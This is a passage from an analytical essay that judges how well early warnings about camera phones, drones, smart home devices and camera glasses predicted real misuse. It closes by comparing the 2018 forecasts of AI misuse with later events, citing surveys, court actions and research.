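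South Korea has some of the best later figures. Illegal filming cases there rose from 585 in 2008 to 6,615 in 2017, and their share of sex crime prosecutions rose from less than 4% to 20%, according to Human Rights Watch's *My Life is Not Your Porn* (2021). The rise then slowed. Cases averaged about 6,000 a year from 2019 to 2023 (Asia Business Daily's *An average of 6,000 illegal filming crimes occur annually*), and the count for 2024 was about 9% higher than the year before. If 2,000 police reports a year counts as misuse at scale, South Korea had passed that mark by 2012, when police received around 2,400 (ABS-CBN's *South Korea spycam crimes put hidden camera industry under scrutiny*). The warnings of mid-2003 therefore came up to nine years before misuse reached that scale.

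These totals include cases involving cameras other than phones. Human Rights Watch interviewed a woman whose employer had given her a clock that streamed video of her bedroom to his phone for at least a month, which is close to what Reiter had predicted. Some of the increase would therefore have happened without camera phones, but the statistics do not show how much.

Most of the early warnings were about strangers in changing rooms. South Korean police data from 2022 partly support this, since only 23.8% of the 6,032 suspects were friends, lovers, relatives or other acquaintances of the victim. But illegal filming was more common in homes than in places such as subways, according to Asia Business Daily's *People You Know Are Scarier*. The schools were right to worry about pupils. Minors now make up more than 20% of South Korean suspects (Asia Business Daily's *Police Weakened in Digital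 Crime Response After Cutting Cyber Investigation Personnel*), and in Japan reported cases involving minors rose nearly sixfold in 2024 (CNN, 2026).

Gym bans could do nothing about pictures taken with consent and later shared without it. Human Rights Watch treats this as a separate category of crime, often involving a former partner. The Irish schoolgirl's picture had already shown how quickly an image could spread between phones, but most early rules covered where people could take photographs, not what they did with them afterwards. South Korean authorities believe that 2.15 million videos involving Korean victims are now on active Korean-language sites, according to The Korea Times' *Korea seeks to allow lawful hacking by investigators* (2026).

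Japan and South Korea also tried a technical safeguard. Since May 2004, phones sold in South Korea have had to make a sound of 60 to 68 decibels when they take a picture, even in silent mode. VICE News reports that people at the time saw the rule as somewhat excessive. According to Asia Business Daily's *Phone with 'Chalkak' Sound to Prevent Hidden Cameras*, the rule is an industry standard, not a law, and users can get round it with silent camera apps. The elevenfold rise in cases happened while the standard was in force. Japanese phones make a sound too, yet police there made a record 9,237 arrests for voyeurism in 2025, partly because a 2023 law had widened the offence.

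The shutter sound may still have deterred some opportunists, but statistics don't count people who were deterred, and neither country kept a comparable group of silent phones. The sound clearly did not keep secret filming rare, and it annoyed honest users. In a South Korean government survey, 85% of respondents said it had inconvenienced them, though the survey was open to anyone and so probably attracted those who disliked the sound most.

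The early debate about camera phones included little about filming police and public events. Passengers filmed a transit officer shooting Oscar Grant in Oakland, California, in 2009, and a 17-year-old, Darnella Frazier, filmed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in 2020. Filming the police is usually not misuse. But anyone proposing strict limits on camera phones in 2003 would have needed to weigh this benefit against the harms, and they could not do that with only a list of harms.

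### Consumer drones

Small camera drones that a beginner could fly became popular after the Chinese company DJI released its first Phantom in January 2013. That April, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asked in a Guardian interview how people would feel if a neighbour they had quarrelled with flew a drone over their house all day. He also worried about terrorists using drones, and about giving every individual the means to fight a war. Pilots and aviation regulators were more concerned about collisions.

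Some people did use drones to spy on their neighbours, but it is hard to establish how often. British police forces recorded about 3,500 drone incidents in 2016, nearly three times as many as in 2015. That total includes near misses, burglaries and deliveries to prisons as well as complaints about snooping, so it cannot be used to judge the prediction about neighbours.

Counts of drones reported by pilots are less precise than they look. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted 238 such reports in 2014 and more than 650 by early August 2015, and later received over 100 a month. But a pilot may see an object for only a second or two. When the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobby flyers, reviewed 764 of the FAA's reports in 2015, it found that only 27 described a near miss. The academy had an interest in finding few near misses, but the reports were public, so others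 could check its count.

Confirmed collisions have been far fewer. In September 2017, a hobbyist's DJI Phantom hit a US Army helicopter near New York. The operator could not see either his drone or the helicopter, so this was carelessness and not misuse. A month later, a drone struck a small passenger plane near Québec City. The helicopter and the plane both landed safely. In January 2025, a drone made a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, which grounded the plane until crews repaired it. People who predicted collisions were right, but many expected far more of them or a malicious pilot.

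The best-known drone incident, at Gatwick Airport near London, may not have involved a drone. The airport closed repeatedly between 19 and 21 December 2018 after people reported drones over the airfield, and the closures disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police considered many witnesses credible, but no authenticated photograph emerged and prosecutors charged nobody. Sussex Police later paid £200,000 to a couple they had wrongly arrested. Someone scoring forecasts against this incident could count a prediction of disruption as correct, because fear of a drone was enough to close the airport, but should leave a prediction of deliberate misuse unresolved.

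Smuggling into prisons by drone grew more steadily and drew less attention at first. Officials in England and Wales recorded no drone incidents at prisons in 2013, two in 2014, 33 in 2015 and about 1,700 in the year to March 2025. Better detection and recording explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. People had long smuggled packages in by throwing them over prison walls, and a drone could carry one to a particular window.

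Armed groups soon proved Schmidt's broader worry correct. By early 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul were dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, also discussed drones as weapons, but by then part of the danger was already visible. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies used DJI drones to find targets and drop explosives, and DJI suspended sales in both countries that April. Soldiers also built attack drones from the kinds of parts hobbyists use for racing. In December 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of a million drones for 2024.

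Most early discussion of hobby drones concerned nuisance neighbours, reckless amateurs or lone terrorists. Soldiers went on to kill the most people with them, far more than warnings about drones over back gardens would have suggested. It is debatable whether a country that defends itself with hobby drones is misusing them, but for a forecaster the important error was misjudging who would kill the most people and how many.

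Early drone rules mainly affected people who were willing to follow them. The United States required hobbyists to register from December 2015, and Britain extended the no-fly zones around its airports after the drone sightings at Gatwick. DJI programmed its drones not to enter restricted areas, which may well have prevented many careless flights. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots could override. Smugglers and soldiers could already choose drones without such limits, or modify drones to remove them.

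### Smart speakers, locks and cameras

Critics of smart home devices mostly feared outsiders, namely hackers and the companies that made the devices. Their fears about the companies were largely about how they handle customers' data, which is a different subject from misuse, but the two can overlap. For example, in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had misused privileged access to watch thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women.

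Hackers also did what researchers had predicted. In 2025, South Korean police arrested four people accused of breaking into more than 120,000 internet-connected cameras in homes and businesses. The group allegedly sold the footage to pornographic websites abroad, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Arrests Suspects for Hacking Over 120,000 IP Cameras* (2025). This case involved more devices than any published collection of smart home abuse by partners, though one hacked camera is hardly equivalent to years of being watched by a husband.

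Security researchers had mostly overlooked attackers who live in the house. In *Safe at Home*, Slupska (2019) reviewed 40 studies of smart home security and found almost no discussion of violence between partners. The studies named 29 attackers in total. The most common were remote attackers on the network (7), external adversaries (6) and internal adversaries (5). The internal adversaries were employees of the company that sold or ran the device, not partners.

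A smart lock made by August shows what this omission meant in practice. The lock has no internet connection of its own and learns who may enter from a phone within Bluetooth range. Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, discusses a case that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had set out in 2017:

1. Alice gives Bob the same "owner" status that she has.
2. She goes out of Bluetooth range of the lock.
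3. Bob puts his phone in airplane mode but leaves Bluetooth on.
4. Alice withdraws his access, but neither phone can tell the lock, so Bob can still get in.

The MIT researchers thought this was unlikely to matter in practice. They argued that an owner can remove another owner anyway, so Alice should not give that status to anyone "she does not trust immensely". But people trust their spouses immensely, and some couples later separate. The researchers had identified how the misuse could happen, but dismissed it because they were not thinking of a spouse as the offender.

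Researchers at University College London (UCL) made a better forecast. In early 2018 they began the Gender and IoT project, named for the Internet of Things, or everyday objects connected to the internet. Morrow reports in *Should We Worry About IoT Being Used as a Weapon* that after about a year the project's leader, Leonie Tanczer, described the threat from these devices to victims of domestic abuse as "imminent but not yet fully expressed". Most of the abuse the team saw still involved spyware on phones and laptops. By then, The New York Times had published an investigation based on more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. Grooten (2018), in *We cannot ignore the increased use of IoT in domestic abuse cases*, urged security experts to take these accounts seriously. He also acknowledged in passing that the security community tends to overstate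 how likely attackers are to exploit technical flaws in connected devices.

The UCL team's interviews supported both the warning and its caution about timing. For *'I Feel Like We're Really Behind the Game'*, Tanczer, Parkin and López-Neira spoke to 34 people from British support services and public bodies between May 2018 and July 2020. The interviewees had heard of abusers using thermostats, doorbells and speakers, but rarely met such cases in daily work, and abuse remained "very phone-based". Some abusers used no special device and repeatedly sent a penny to the victim's bank account with a message in the payment reference. Most interviewees expected smart home abuse to grow, and one compared it to the position of social media a few years earlier.

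Technical skill turned out to matter little. The abuser often buys the device, sets it up and keeps the main account, and can then watch a camera or turn off the heating through the ordinary app. *Spy-oT* (Turk and Hutchings, 2025) asked people with different levels of expertise to look for abusive uses of smart devices, and all of them concentrated on non-technical methods. *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox* (Hutchings) explains that such abuse is hard to block because the software cannot distinguish a parent checking that a child has reached school from a man monitoring his partner.

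No good figure exists for how common this is. For *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices*, Moh, Datta and colleagues surveyed 483 American adults in 2022, and 19% reported that someone had misused one of their devices in the previous five years. But the survey counted any use without explicit permission that made the owner uncomfortable, which could include a guest changing the thermostat. It asked people about misuse of devices they owned, or about their own misuse of someone else's, so it could easily have missed the victim the UCL team was most worried about, a woman whose husband owned the camera and watched her through it.

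Charity records concentrate on serious cases and combine many technologies. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, referred 168 cases to its technology team in 2018 and 512 in 2024, according to its report *Leading the way*. The number reached 967 in the year to March 2026 (Today's Family Lawyer, *Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals*). The team mostly receives complex cases, and it also handles economic abuse, which 43% of those referred had experienced. The figures fit the UCL forecast of growth but cannot confirm it for smart home devices.

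Lawmakers responded to the threat of hackers by banning the sale of connected devices that share a default password, in California from 2020 and in Britain from 2024. This is sensible protection against a stranger who tries thousands of cameras at once, but it does nothing about someone who chose the password. Privacy International's *Internet of Things provides new vector for domestic abuse* warns that even removing a device can be dangerous for a victim, since it may escalate the conflict.

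### The problem of choosing controversial products

Camera phones, drones and smart home devices, like the AirTag and Google Glass, are worth comparing because they became controversial. Choosing devices this way makes early critics look more accurate than they were. Suppose critics warned about 50 new devices and people seriously misused 10 of them. Someone who studied only those 10 would find that the critics had been right every time, even though 80% of the devices they warned about were not seriously misused.

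My Friend Cayla was a talking doll with a microphone and a Bluetooth connection to a phone. In December 2016, the Norwegian Consumer Council showed that anyone nearby could connect to the doll without a password, then listen to a child or speak through the toy. Two months later, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned it as a concealed surveillance device and told parents to destroy it. The fears were as vivid as any about camera phones, but well-documented cases of a stranger using the doll this way, outside a demonstration, are hard to find.

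The ban may have prevented some, but families in other countries still had the doll, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better explanation is that the doll was of little use to an offender. A stranger had to come within a few metres of one particular child's toy while it was switched on, and most offenders had easier ways to reach children. The voyeur already had a camera phone in his pocket, could use it almost anywhere, and could trade or sell the pictures. The abusive husband had installed the camera himself. A forecaster could have noticed these differences by asking who would want to misuse the device and what effort it would save them, although one doll is too little evidence to say how often asking this leads to a correct forecast.

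## Did the warnings about camera glasses come true?

Camera glasses let the wearer take photographs and videos without holding up a phone. Critics of Google Glass in 2013 and of Facebook's Ray-Ban Stories in 2021 predicted that people would use the glasses to film strangers secretly. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers before many people owned it. Facebook, now called Meta, has since sold millions of pairs, so the second prediction is much easier to check.

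### Google Glass

In April 2013, Google began delivering Glass to "Explorers", early users who paid $1,500 each. The device was a frame with a small screen above the right eye and a camera beside it. It had no recording light, but Google pointed out that the screen lit up in use and that wearers had to speak or touch the frame to start recording, which people nearby could notice.

Opposition to Google Glass began before the first deliveries. In March 2013 a Seattle bar, the 5 Point Cafe, banned Glass, partly as a joke. On 16 May, eight members of the US Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Larry Page, to ask how Google would protect people who did not use Glass, and whether a wearer could use face recognition to look up a stranger. Two weeks later, Google announced that it would not approve any face-recognition apps for Glass "at this time".

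The ban covered only apps that Google approved. A small developer still promoted NameTag, an app meant to match a face seen through Glass with online profiles. In February 2014, Senator Al Franken asked the developer to delay the app's release.

Google ended consumer sales of Glass in January 2015 and never published how many it had sold. Well-documented cases of people using Glass to film others secretly are hard to find. In one of the best-known Glass incidents, federal agents questioned a man in an Ohio cinema in January 2014 because they suspected him of recording the film, but his Glass was switched off and he was wearing it for its prescription lenses.

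### The launch of Ray-Ban Stories

Ray-Ban Stories went on sale on 9 September 2021. They looked like Ray-Ban's ordinary Wayfarer sunglasses but had two cameras and could record videos of up to 30 seconds. A small white light came on during recording. *Through Facebook's looking-glass*, by Menéndez González, reports Facebook's claim that this light made people more aware of being recorded than a phone camera does. This was a public forecast of how well a safeguard would work, and later tests could check it.

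The Irish and Italian privacy regulators questioned the glasses' indicator light eight days after the launch. A statement from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2021) said that people can generally see a phone when it is filming them, whereas the glasses had only "a very small indicator light". Nobody had shown the regulators that Facebook or Ray-Ban had tested the light comprehensively in the field. They asked Facebook to show that it worked and to run a campaign telling the public about it. They objected that Facebook was relying on the light without evidence, but they did not predict that it would fail.

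The Week's *Facebook's new smart glasses raise 'about a million concerns' about privacy* reports that a Wall Street Journal reporter filmed more than 20 people without their noticing, and that a BuzzFeed News reporter hid the light while recording. Facebook replied that hiding the light broke its terms of service, but that rule would probably deter few people who wanted to film in secret.

Facebook had been warned about this before the launch. A company executive told BuzzFeed News that Facebook added the light after consulting privacy groups, according to an extract in Zeus News. One adviser was Jeremy Greenberg of the Future of Privacy Forum, which Facebook partly funds. He suggested a second cue as well as a light because he expected that someone could disable the light. Access Now, a digital rights group, attended a Facebook design workshop in May 2020. In *Why you shouldn’t buy Facebook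 Ray-Ban smart glasses*, Leufer (2021) writes that Facebook ignored the group's main recommendation, which was to give priority to alerting bystanders. He suggested a red light, a loud beep or a frame that people could tell apart from normal Ray-Bans.

Other commentators were less worried. Mike Masnick, in a post reproduced in Mesazona's *SNOOPERVISION* (2021), thought that at least some of the concerns were a typical moral panic, like the alarm when the camera was invented. Hackett and Harty (2021) write that one of them had assumed the product was "dead on arrival" because Google Glass and Snap's Spectacles had failed. He then learned that a guest had worn a pair throughout his wedding without him noticing. He had probably underestimated how well the glasses would sell by judging them from the earlier ones, which were much easier to spot.

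Meta published its expectations in July 2022, in its first human rights report. PetaPixel's *Meta Admits Smart Glasses Put Privacy at Risk, Offers No Solutions* (2022) notes that the report listed "informed consent from bystanders" among the glasses' main risks. Meta also acknowledged that people might use the glasses to film others without consent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta tries to ascertain its impact on society* (2022). The report came out ten months after the launch, too late to be a launch forecast, but it described work done in 2020 and 2021. Two US senators have since written that Meta identified the risks to bystanders before it released the glasses. If they are right, Meta foresaw this kind of harm and sold the glasses with a safeguard that its advisers had doubted.

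### What happened as sales grew

Ray-Ban Stories sold slowly. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs by February 2023, and that owners were actively using fewer than a tenth of them. The next model, Ray-Ban Meta, came out in autumn 2023 with a better camera and live streaming to Instagram and Facebook. Meta later added an AI assistant that can describe what is in front of the camera.

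Sales then grew quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, companies shipped roughly 2.25 million pairs of smart glasses without a display, 167% more than a year earlier, and Meta had 69.2% of the market (Sataua, 2026, *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans*). Meta therefore shipped about 1.6 million pairs in three months, a rate of more than 6 million a year.

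Reports of covert filming became common too. In October 2025, the news site 404 Media found Instagram accounts that showed men wearing the glasses into massage parlours and asking the workers for sex. The accounts had hundreds of thousands of followers. *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) also cites a BBC report about a woman whose phone number appeared with a video of her. Strangers bombarded her with calls, and men who had seen the video came to her workplace. *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* (CBS News, 2026) describes how Toluwa Omitowoju found out that a man had filmed her. Friends sent her the video, which she thinks had more than 200,000 views.

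Techwalla's *Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* reports that when a woman known as "Alice" asked a man to take down a video that had passed 40,000 views, he told her he would remove it for a fee. None of the launch warnings described above mentioned such a demand, although it is close to ordinary blackmail.

### The University of Sydney study

The most systematic evidence comes from a preprint that Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston of the University of Sydney published in August 2026. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*, they searched Instagram for hashtags and keywords popular with "pick-up artists", men who perform and teach techniques for approaching women, and gathered 350 videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. Each video showed someone approaching women in a public or semi-public place with no sign that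 the interest was mutual.

The researchers found that harassment was more severe when the filming seemed more covert. In a subset of covert videos shot from the man's point of view, they classified around 60% of the interactions as potential harassment, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). In about 43% of the videos analysed, the women also faced abusive comments online, and some commenters revealed personal details. *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) applied the 60% figure to the whole sample, which overstates the university's finding.

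The study can't show what share of wearers misuse their glasses, because the researchers looked where they expected to find harassment and nobody knows how many harmless videos other wearers made over the same period. Staged and real harassment are often hard to tell apart, so the researchers also included videos that looked staged, and some of the women may have been acting. But the sample leaves out anything that men filmed and kept or shared privately, which might include the worst voyeurism.

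The link between covertness and severity has several possible explanations. Hiding the camera may embolden men, men who already intend to harass women may prefer to hide it, and women who notice a camera may walk away before the encounter gets worse. Egliston said he and several colleagues wrote in 2021 that Meta's safeguards were insufficient. Their warning holds up well, but they were partly judging their own forecast. A second team that did not know the hypothesis could classify the same videos to check the results.

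Some of these men would have filmed women anyway, since glasses with hidden cameras were on sale long before Meta's. Meta's glasses probably made more difference to men who would never have bought spy equipment, because the glasses came from a familiar brand and made uploading or streaming easy. The Sydney sample doesn't show how large that group is.

### Prosecutors, bans and blind users

Several countries now have criminal cases involving smart glasses. French prosecutors are investigating videos of women filmed without their knowledge, according to CIVICUS's *Smart glasses are covert recording devices* (2026). In Germany, HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, has filed a complaint against Meta.

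Two earlier cases involved an exam and a truck attack rather than harassment. Japanese police referred a student to prosecutors in 2024 for photographing a university entrance exam with smart glasses and asking for answers online. The FBI said that the man who killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 had used Meta glasses to record the area on an earlier visit. These cases show a wider range of misuse than most launch critics described, but not how common it is. Crime statistics generally do not separate glasses from other hidden cameras.

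Venues and governments have reacted faster than courts have ruled. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) describes New York's ban on recording eyewear in all 1,240 of its courts, starting 20 July 2026. Anyone who arrives wearing a pair, including lawyers, must hand it to court officers. A British organiser of Comic-Con events also banned the glasses. *Governments Draw the Line on Where AI Glasses Can Go* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Western Australia has banned recording glasses in public schools and that Norway's government is considering a temporary ban in places such as beaches, schools and gyms with changing rooms. On 13 October, the European Data Protection Board told makers to give bystanders a warning they cannot miss, much as Access Now had done in 2020.

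These bans also burden people who depend on the glasses. A blind wearer can ask the AI assistant to read a label or describe a room while keeping both hands free for a cane or a guide dog. In July 2026, Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland. Tom Sulston of the Australian group Digital Rights Watch, who wants bans in hospitals, schools and workplaces, told CIVICUS that help for blind people was one of very few good uses. New York's court ban also covers prescription frames with a camera, so someone who needs them to see must bring another pair.

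Hamburg's data protection commissioner proposed treating blind wearers case by case. According to PPC Land (2026), the regulator accepted that blind wearers' need to navigate and identify objects could sometimes outweigh a bystander's objection, partly because a cane, a dog's harness or an armband often makes these wearers recognisable. Such an exemption would preserve much of the benefit, but staff at a swimming pool would still have to judge who qualified.

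### Meta's defence and the recording light

Meta has mainly defended the glasses by pointing to their recording light. The company told Sataua that it had "built privacy into the camera for the glasses from the ground up", that the light flashes whenever someone takes a photo or video, and that wearers cannot turn it off. It also says photos and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them.

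According to Cole, people had nevertheless been modifying the glasses for years to disable the light. On 7 July 2026, 58 months after the launch of Ray-Ban Stories, Meta announced an update that turns off the camera if the glasses detect that someone has physically tampered with the light or destroyed it. Like Apple's changes to AirTag alerts, the update could improve devices that people already owned, but Greenberg had raised the problem before the first pair of glasses went on sale.

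The update did not help bystanders who cannot see the light even when it is intact. In September 2026, the Hamburg regulator published a report for which its staff had taken apart the 2023 model of Ray-Ban Meta. They found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to someone standing close and looking directly at the frame. On the later Gen 2 model, the light does not come on at all when the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings. The staff also got past the check for a blocked light, but they did at least some of their testing in autumn 2025, so this result may not apply to glasses with the July update.

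This is the best available check on Facebook's 2021 claim that the light on its glasses made people more aware of being recorded than a phone does. The claim was wrong, at least outdoors. Constantin reports that Meta has been testing glasses that would keep the light off while their sensors stay on.

Meta has also tried to deal with the videos after people post them. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in July 2026 that the platform would remove clips that harass people, including "pickup line" videos, and Meta removed some accounts. Almost a month later, 404 Media's reporter could still easily find many such clips. Moderation is difficult because a covertly filmed conversation can look like an ordinary one, so moderators can't tell from the video alone whether the woman agreed to appear.

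Bystanders have started using tools to detect camera glasses. Yves Jeanrenaud, an academic, wrote a free app called Nearby Glasses that notifies people when Meta's glasses are close. It had passed 100,000 downloads by August 2026, although Jeanrenaud calls it imperfect. According to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026), an international group of regulators known as the Berlin Group had already suggested in 2015 that very small recording devices should make their presence known by non-visual means, such as broadcasting a signal.

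### Complaints about Meta's own data handling

Much of the anger over the glasses is directed at Meta rather than at wearers. Swedish journalists reported in March 2026 that contract workers in Kenya were viewing sexual and violent footage from the glasses to train Meta's AI. Meta ended the contract, and more than 70 people sued. In October, owners complained that an update had caused their glasses to record conversations without their consent, and Meta said it had fixed the problem. The first case concerns how Meta handles data and the second seems to be a malfunction, so neither counts as misuse by a wearer.

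Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey raised these complaints, along with covert filming, when they opened an inquiry on 29 October 2026. The inquiry is a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, not a formal committee investigation. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes their charge that Meta had "launched a product tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". They asked what safety testing Meta had done before release and whether it had specifically considered voyeurism. Meta had until 25 November to respond, according to *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026). A full answer would help establish what Meta had forecast. Outsiders know about that mostly from a few lines in its 2022 report.

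Leufer warned in 2021 about covert filming and about Facebook's collection of wearers' data. The Kenyan scandal supports only the warning about data collection.

### Face recognition

The face recognition part of the old prediction remains unresolved. The members of Congress who wrote to Google in 2013 imagined a wearer identifying a stranger by looking at them. Facebook considered this for the 2021 glasses but dropped it because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). Four weeks after the glasses launched, Menéndez González wrote that a later version might include it.

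In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that wearers could identify strangers without waiting for Meta to add face recognition to its glasses. They sent video from a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer, where software picked out faces and ran them through public face-search engines. The students could then greet strangers by name. They did not release their code. Meta correctly answered that the same software would work with pictures from any camera, but people are more likely to notice a stranger pointing a phone at them. The demonstration proved that this misuse was possible, but it did not show that anyone was doing it regularly.

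By February 2026, Meta itself was planning such a feature, according to an internal memo reported by The New York Times. "Name Tag" would let wearers identify people and get information about them through the assistant. Meta intended to present it at a conference for the blind before offering it to the general public. The memo recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy with other matters. Whoever wrote that was, in effect, forecasting opposition and planning around it.

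The opposition came anyway. In March, Senators Markey, Wyden and Jeff Merkley demanded details of the plan, while acknowledging that face recognition might offer real benefits to blind people (Senator Edward Markey's office, *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology*, 2026). In April, 75 civil liberties organisations urged Meta to stop. In a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), they warned that the feature would help abusers locate and track women and that immigration agents could use it against Latino, Asian and Black people. EPIC (2026), a Washington privacy group, warned in a separate letter that Meta itself could track the public, even if it limited the names it showed to wearers.

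In June 2026, WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that face-recognition software was already present but dormant. Someone could trigger it manually to identify people the glasses had encountered before. Later that month, Meta changed the software so that this no longer worked. The Hamburg investigators found empty database tables for storing and grouping faces, but no sign that face recognition was running. Their tests and the June reports probably concerned different versions of the software.

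Meta had still not released Name Tag to the public when the Hamburg report appeared in September. The prediction that wearers will identify strangers at scale is therefore unresolved, 13 years after Congress first asked about it. It should not count as a success yet, or as a false alarm, because companies held the feature back in 2013 and 2021 and Meta disabled the dormant version in 2026. Counting police cases in which an offender used glasses to identify a stranger could help settle it.

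### Were the Glass-era warnings wrong or early?

The warnings of 2013 were mostly wrong about Google Glass. Critics expected a wave of covert filming, but the product disappeared without one. They also overestimated how useful it would be to offenders. Glass was expensive and looked like nothing else people wore, so it was poorly suited to filming people secretly.

The same warnings look about ten years early as forecasts about camera glasses in general. Covert filming became a visible problem once the glasses looked ordinary, cost a few hundred dollars and connected to a social network. In opinions from 2014, 2015 and 2019, European regulators noted that smart glasses as a class lack the usual signs of recording, such as a raised phone. These warnings were more useful than most complaints about Glass because they identified the feature that would matter in any later product.

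Calling every early warning correct would be too generous, because a critic who can wait any number of years and count any later product can hardly be wrong. A fair scorer would mark the 2013 warnings as incorrect for Glass and give full credit only to people who said what would have to change, for example that covert filming would spread once the cameras became cheap and hard to see. Few of the complaints about Glass were that specific.

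The backlash may also have prevented some misuse. People mocked wearers as "Glassholes" and bars turned them away, which probably made Glass less attractive to buy. But Glass was also expensive, with a short battery life and few obvious uses, and no one can know how it would have sold without the criticism. The backlash may even have made the later problem worse. If manufacturers learned from Glass that people dislike visible cameras, one way to sell more glasses was to hide the camera better. The G7 authorities observe that makers now focus on discreet designs that are "intentionally indistinguishable from ordinary glasses".

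### Scoring the 2021 forecast

| Component | Irish and Italian regulators | Other launch critics | Facebook/Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Correct | Correct | Correct in its 2022 report |
| Offender and victim | Not specified | Partly correct | Little published detail |
| Scale | No estimate | No estimate | No published estimate |
| Timing | No date | No date | No date |
| Safeguards | Right to doubt the light | Correct that the light was inadequate | Wrong about the light |

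The regulators did best on the safeguard, which was almost the only thing they discussed. They asked for evidence in September 2021, and five years later another regulator examined the light and found the weakness they had suspected. Their statement is harder to score because they said only that the safeguard was unproven, which would not have been wrong even if it had worked. Leufer made a riskier claim, that the light was not effective, and Greenberg was right about the more specific problem of people disabling it.

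The critics were less accurate about who the offenders would be. Leufer's article warned of "stalkers and spies", who would want to keep their recordings to themselves. Many of the best-documented offenders wanted an audience and posted their videos openly, often on Meta's own platform, where some built large followings. A reviewer who had foreseen this in 2021 might have paid as much attention to Instagram's rules as to the size of the light. Leufer was more accurate about the victims, since he expected the harm to fall disproportionately on marginalised groups, but he did not specifically predict that men would film women to entertain other men.

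Meta had a long time to act on the warnings. If 404 Media's investigation of October 2025 marks the first documented misuse at scale, the regulators' warning came 49 months earlier and Access Now's advice, from May 2020, came 65 months earlier. Misuse at scale could also reasonably be dated from September 2023, when the oldest videos in the Sydney sample appeared, which would cut the regulators' lead to 24 months. Either way, most of the glasses now in use were made after Meta was warned that the light might not be enough.

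No critic estimated the scale of misuse, and a high estimate would have seemed far too high for the first year and a half. Only about 300,000 pairs had sold and most of them lay unused, so there were few opportunities for misuse. A forecaster could have dealt with this by predicting sales separately from the share of wearers who would film people secretly. Shipments now provide a reasonable estimate of sales, but there is still no good measurement of that share.

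## Which misuses of public AI generators were forecast, and which were ranked wrongly?

AI generators produce text, images, voices or video on request. Researchers and developers published long lists of their possible misuses from 2018 onwards, years before most people could use them. ChatGPT, for example, opened to the public only in November 2022. The lists correctly included fraud, propaganda and fake videos of politicians. They said little about fake sexual images of women, although by 2019 these made up nearly all the deepfake videos that anyone could find online. (Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI.)

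### What the early forecasters expected

The best-known early forecast is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Its 26 authors came from universities, research groups and companies, and drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. They considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and divided the threats into digital, physical and political ones. Their main argument was that AI could reduce the skilled work an attack takes. A phishing email tailored to one person takes such work, so criminals save these emails for valuable targets. If AI did the work, more criminals could send them, and to many more people.

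Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen. The table compares six of them with what had happened by the end of the five years and what has happened by now. The ransomware and cleaning robot scenarios come from short fictional stories in the report.

| Scenario | By February 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals imitate a real person's voice or face to deceive a victim | Yes, by voice | Yes, also in video calls |
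| A realistic video shows a leader saying something they never said | Yes, but crude | Yes |
| Voters in swing districts receive individually tailored disinformation | No well-documented campaign | Possible, but effect on an election unproven |
| Ransomware that keeps finding new flaws infects hundreds of millions of devices | No | No known case |
| Terrorists deliver explosives with drones or driverless vehicles | Drones only | Drones only |
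| A cleaning robot carries a bomb to a government minister | No | No known case |

Three of the six had happened in some form by the deadline, although Islamic State was already using drones this way before the report came out. A crude fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender appeared in March 2022. The short, general descriptions did better than the detailed stories, which is unsurprising because each added detail can turn out wrong. Six scenarios are too few to score the whole report.

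AI-assisted hacking shows why a demonstration should not count as a case of misuse. PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, was a prototype by researchers at New York University. In July 2025, Ukrainian officials had reported LameHug, a real attack that used a language model to write commands, and linked it to Russian state hackers.

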